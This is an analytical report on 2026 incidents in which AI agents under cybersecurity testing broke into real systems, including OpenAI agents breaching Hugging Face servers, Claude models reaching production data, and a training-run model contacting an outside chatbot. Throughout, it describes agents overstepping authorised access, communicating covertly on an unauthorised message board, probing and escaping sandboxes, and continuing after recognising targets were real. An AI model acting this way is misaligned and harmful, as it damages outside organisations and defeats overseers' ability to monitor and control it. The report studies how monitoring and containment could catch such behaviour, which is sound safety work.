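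Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used other people's accounts on several services and took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Separately, they gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

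OpenAI had given Sol a High rating for cybersecurity in June. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, and OpenAI's accounts of the breach give no Preparedness rating for that model. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group after completing its investigation, but did not say whether the group had considered the model before. The test that went wrong was meant to provide the evidence for such an assessment.

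OpenAI had several chances to step in before the breach:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July alert still didn't understand the importance of the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop |
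| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to the breach | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

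Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7–13 July. Their review therefore can't settle what went wrong in May and June.

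The behaviour began in training. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common as the run progressed. Comparing checkpoints could have revealed this before July, which supports the case for recurring tests. But OpenAI found the trend with monitors it had improved after the breach, when it knew what to look for. A tester in May might not have thought to count messages between agents that were supposed to be working separately.

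OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A monitor that only watches doesn't lower a model's score the way a safeguard that blocks its actions does, so OpenAI could have used one without making the tests less accurate.

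The choice of tasks also made the test more dangerous. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI could have left out the unsolved tasks, but then it couldn't have seen when a model first became able to solve them. It is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

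OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the system prompt and software that ChatGPT uses. If that figure is right, the product would have been much safer than the model under test, and a company that judges the danger of a test by its product's behavior will badly underestimate it.

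Shutting the model down was also complicated. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had locked down the parameters of that whole family of research models, then found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company can't reliably withdraw a model unless it knows where all the saved versions are.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to real systems in six of them, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left them connected. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not break out of the environment, and they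 mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data, and carried on after recognising the systems were probably real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but rightly adds that three uncontrolled cases can't establish this.

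The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 before their incidents, so only the third model was clearly unreleased when it caused harm. Anthropic also doesn't say what other dangerous-capability tests that model had been through. All three models had received safety training, but they ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models.

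The models used only basic techniques, so a model well below a company's cybersecurity threshold could have done much of the same damage. Anthropic needed someone to check that the network was closed before the tests began and someone to read the logs while they ran, and it says both would have helped. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them on 27 July, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its post.

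Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That is fair for a model that was misinformed about its surroundings, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had worked out the truth. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Some of those guardrails were switched off in the tests that went wrong, and Anthropic had itself stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. The Greek site InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company says this decision was unrelated to safety incidents.

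### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its August pause in reinforcement learning, another model, a research model still in training, exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, IT之家 reports. It used this access to contact an outside chatbot, and a second model assigned to monitor the training caught it, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

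The monitoring that OpenAI had extended since July therefore worked, though the run continued for hours after the first flag. There is no public record of which capability tests the model or its earlier checkpoints had undergone. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training runs eight days after the incident.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both training and "internal inference" on 1 October, so the pause also affected the models' use inside the company. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents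 could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be a route that agents with more skill could exploit undetected, and OpenAI's next models will be more skilful.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

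The same article reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour in July. The publicised incidents are evidently a small share of the total. But the figure doesn't separate released models from unreleased ones, or serious intrusions from trivial ones, so it can't be used to work out how much harm a particular kind of test would have prevented.

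Outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought that even the Hugging Face breach would apparently not count as a reportable incident under the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Which checks could have come in time

On the invented calendar, a test on 13 April could limit what the programmers do with checkpoint B from that day on. It would come too late for anything the model did in training between 13 March and 13 April, and it couldn't prevent harm during the test itself, such as the harm at Hugging Face. This kind of test might have helped with OpenAI's long-horizon model if the test had run for enough hours.

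For those two stages the developer needs containment before it has a full test result. How strong the containment must be depends on how well the model can hack, and the developer has to let the model hack to find that out. It can start by giving checkpoint A some easy hacking tasks in March, in a monitored environment built to hold a much better hacker. If A does well, the developer can strengthen the environment before training B. It can also assume from the start that each new model will be better than the last one at escaping, and accept that some of the containment will be unnecessary if that turns out to be wrong.

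OpenAI took a similar step with Astra on 7 August. After internal tests suggested that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, it paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the work was still paused on 18 August. This is the clearest case from 2026 of a capability test leading a company to restrict its own use of a model before release, and it shows that early test results can matter to developers as well as customers.

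A check's value also depends on whether anyone acts on it. On 27 June OpenAI had the right alert, traced it to the right test, and let the test continue. Its later system, Control Room, makes that less likely in one respect. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, and that a monitoring system can order a job to stop. If Control Room fails, no job can get any output from a model. These rules cover tests as well as training, so they would have applied to the July hacking runs. People still have to approve the safety cases, and a monitor that doesn't detect a new kind of misbehaviour won't order a stop.

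### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before public release also prevented some harm in 2026. In the clearest case, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

This is a real success because of the scale of a public release. With millions of customers, even a model that rarely oversteps its authority would do so many times a day, on computers the developer doesn't control.

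The decision is also evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release when its tests go badly, which some critics had doubted. But a tendency to overstep is at least as worrying in a model that can reach the company's source code as in one released to customers. OpenAI has not made public whether employees used GPT-6.1 for ordinary work before it found the fault, or what tests the model had passed by then. The decision protected customers, but it is weak evidence of whether testing came early enough to protect anyone else.

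### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, asked companies how they handled this earlier stage. The published answers are from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are not among the respondents.

One survey question was whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal deployment. One company said deployment had followed all its outside tests for hacking, scheming (covertly working against the developer) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Another said its outside tests had come after deployment. The third gave no answer. The question was only for companies that had reported outside tests elsewhere in the survey, so a company that left it blank wasn't necessarily hiding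 something.

The institute also asked what testing and safeguards each company required for broad internal deployment.

| Company | Testing required | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Formal risk management, less strict than for external release | Protections against misuse, limits on access to helpful-only models, logging, analysis of all internal use, live monitoring |
| xAI | No formal requirements | Logging of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days |
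| OpenAI | Chose none of the options; cited its rule on safeguards during development for models at or forecast to reach Critical | Referred to the same answer |

OpenAI added that it had no Critical models at the time, so its answer described what it would do for a future model and left out what it required for the models its staff were using. xAI's answer was less reassuring but clearer. A company can use logs to investigate an incident afterwards, but they don't prevent one unless somebody is reading them.

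Zhipu's answers look the strongest, but they are self-reported, with no test dates or records to check them against. An honest answer can also mislead. By July 2026 OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but it wasn't monitoring the hacking tests in which the breach began. The survey's questions also covered only "broad" internal deployment. Only a few employees used the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a company could have answered every question accurately without mentioning such a model.
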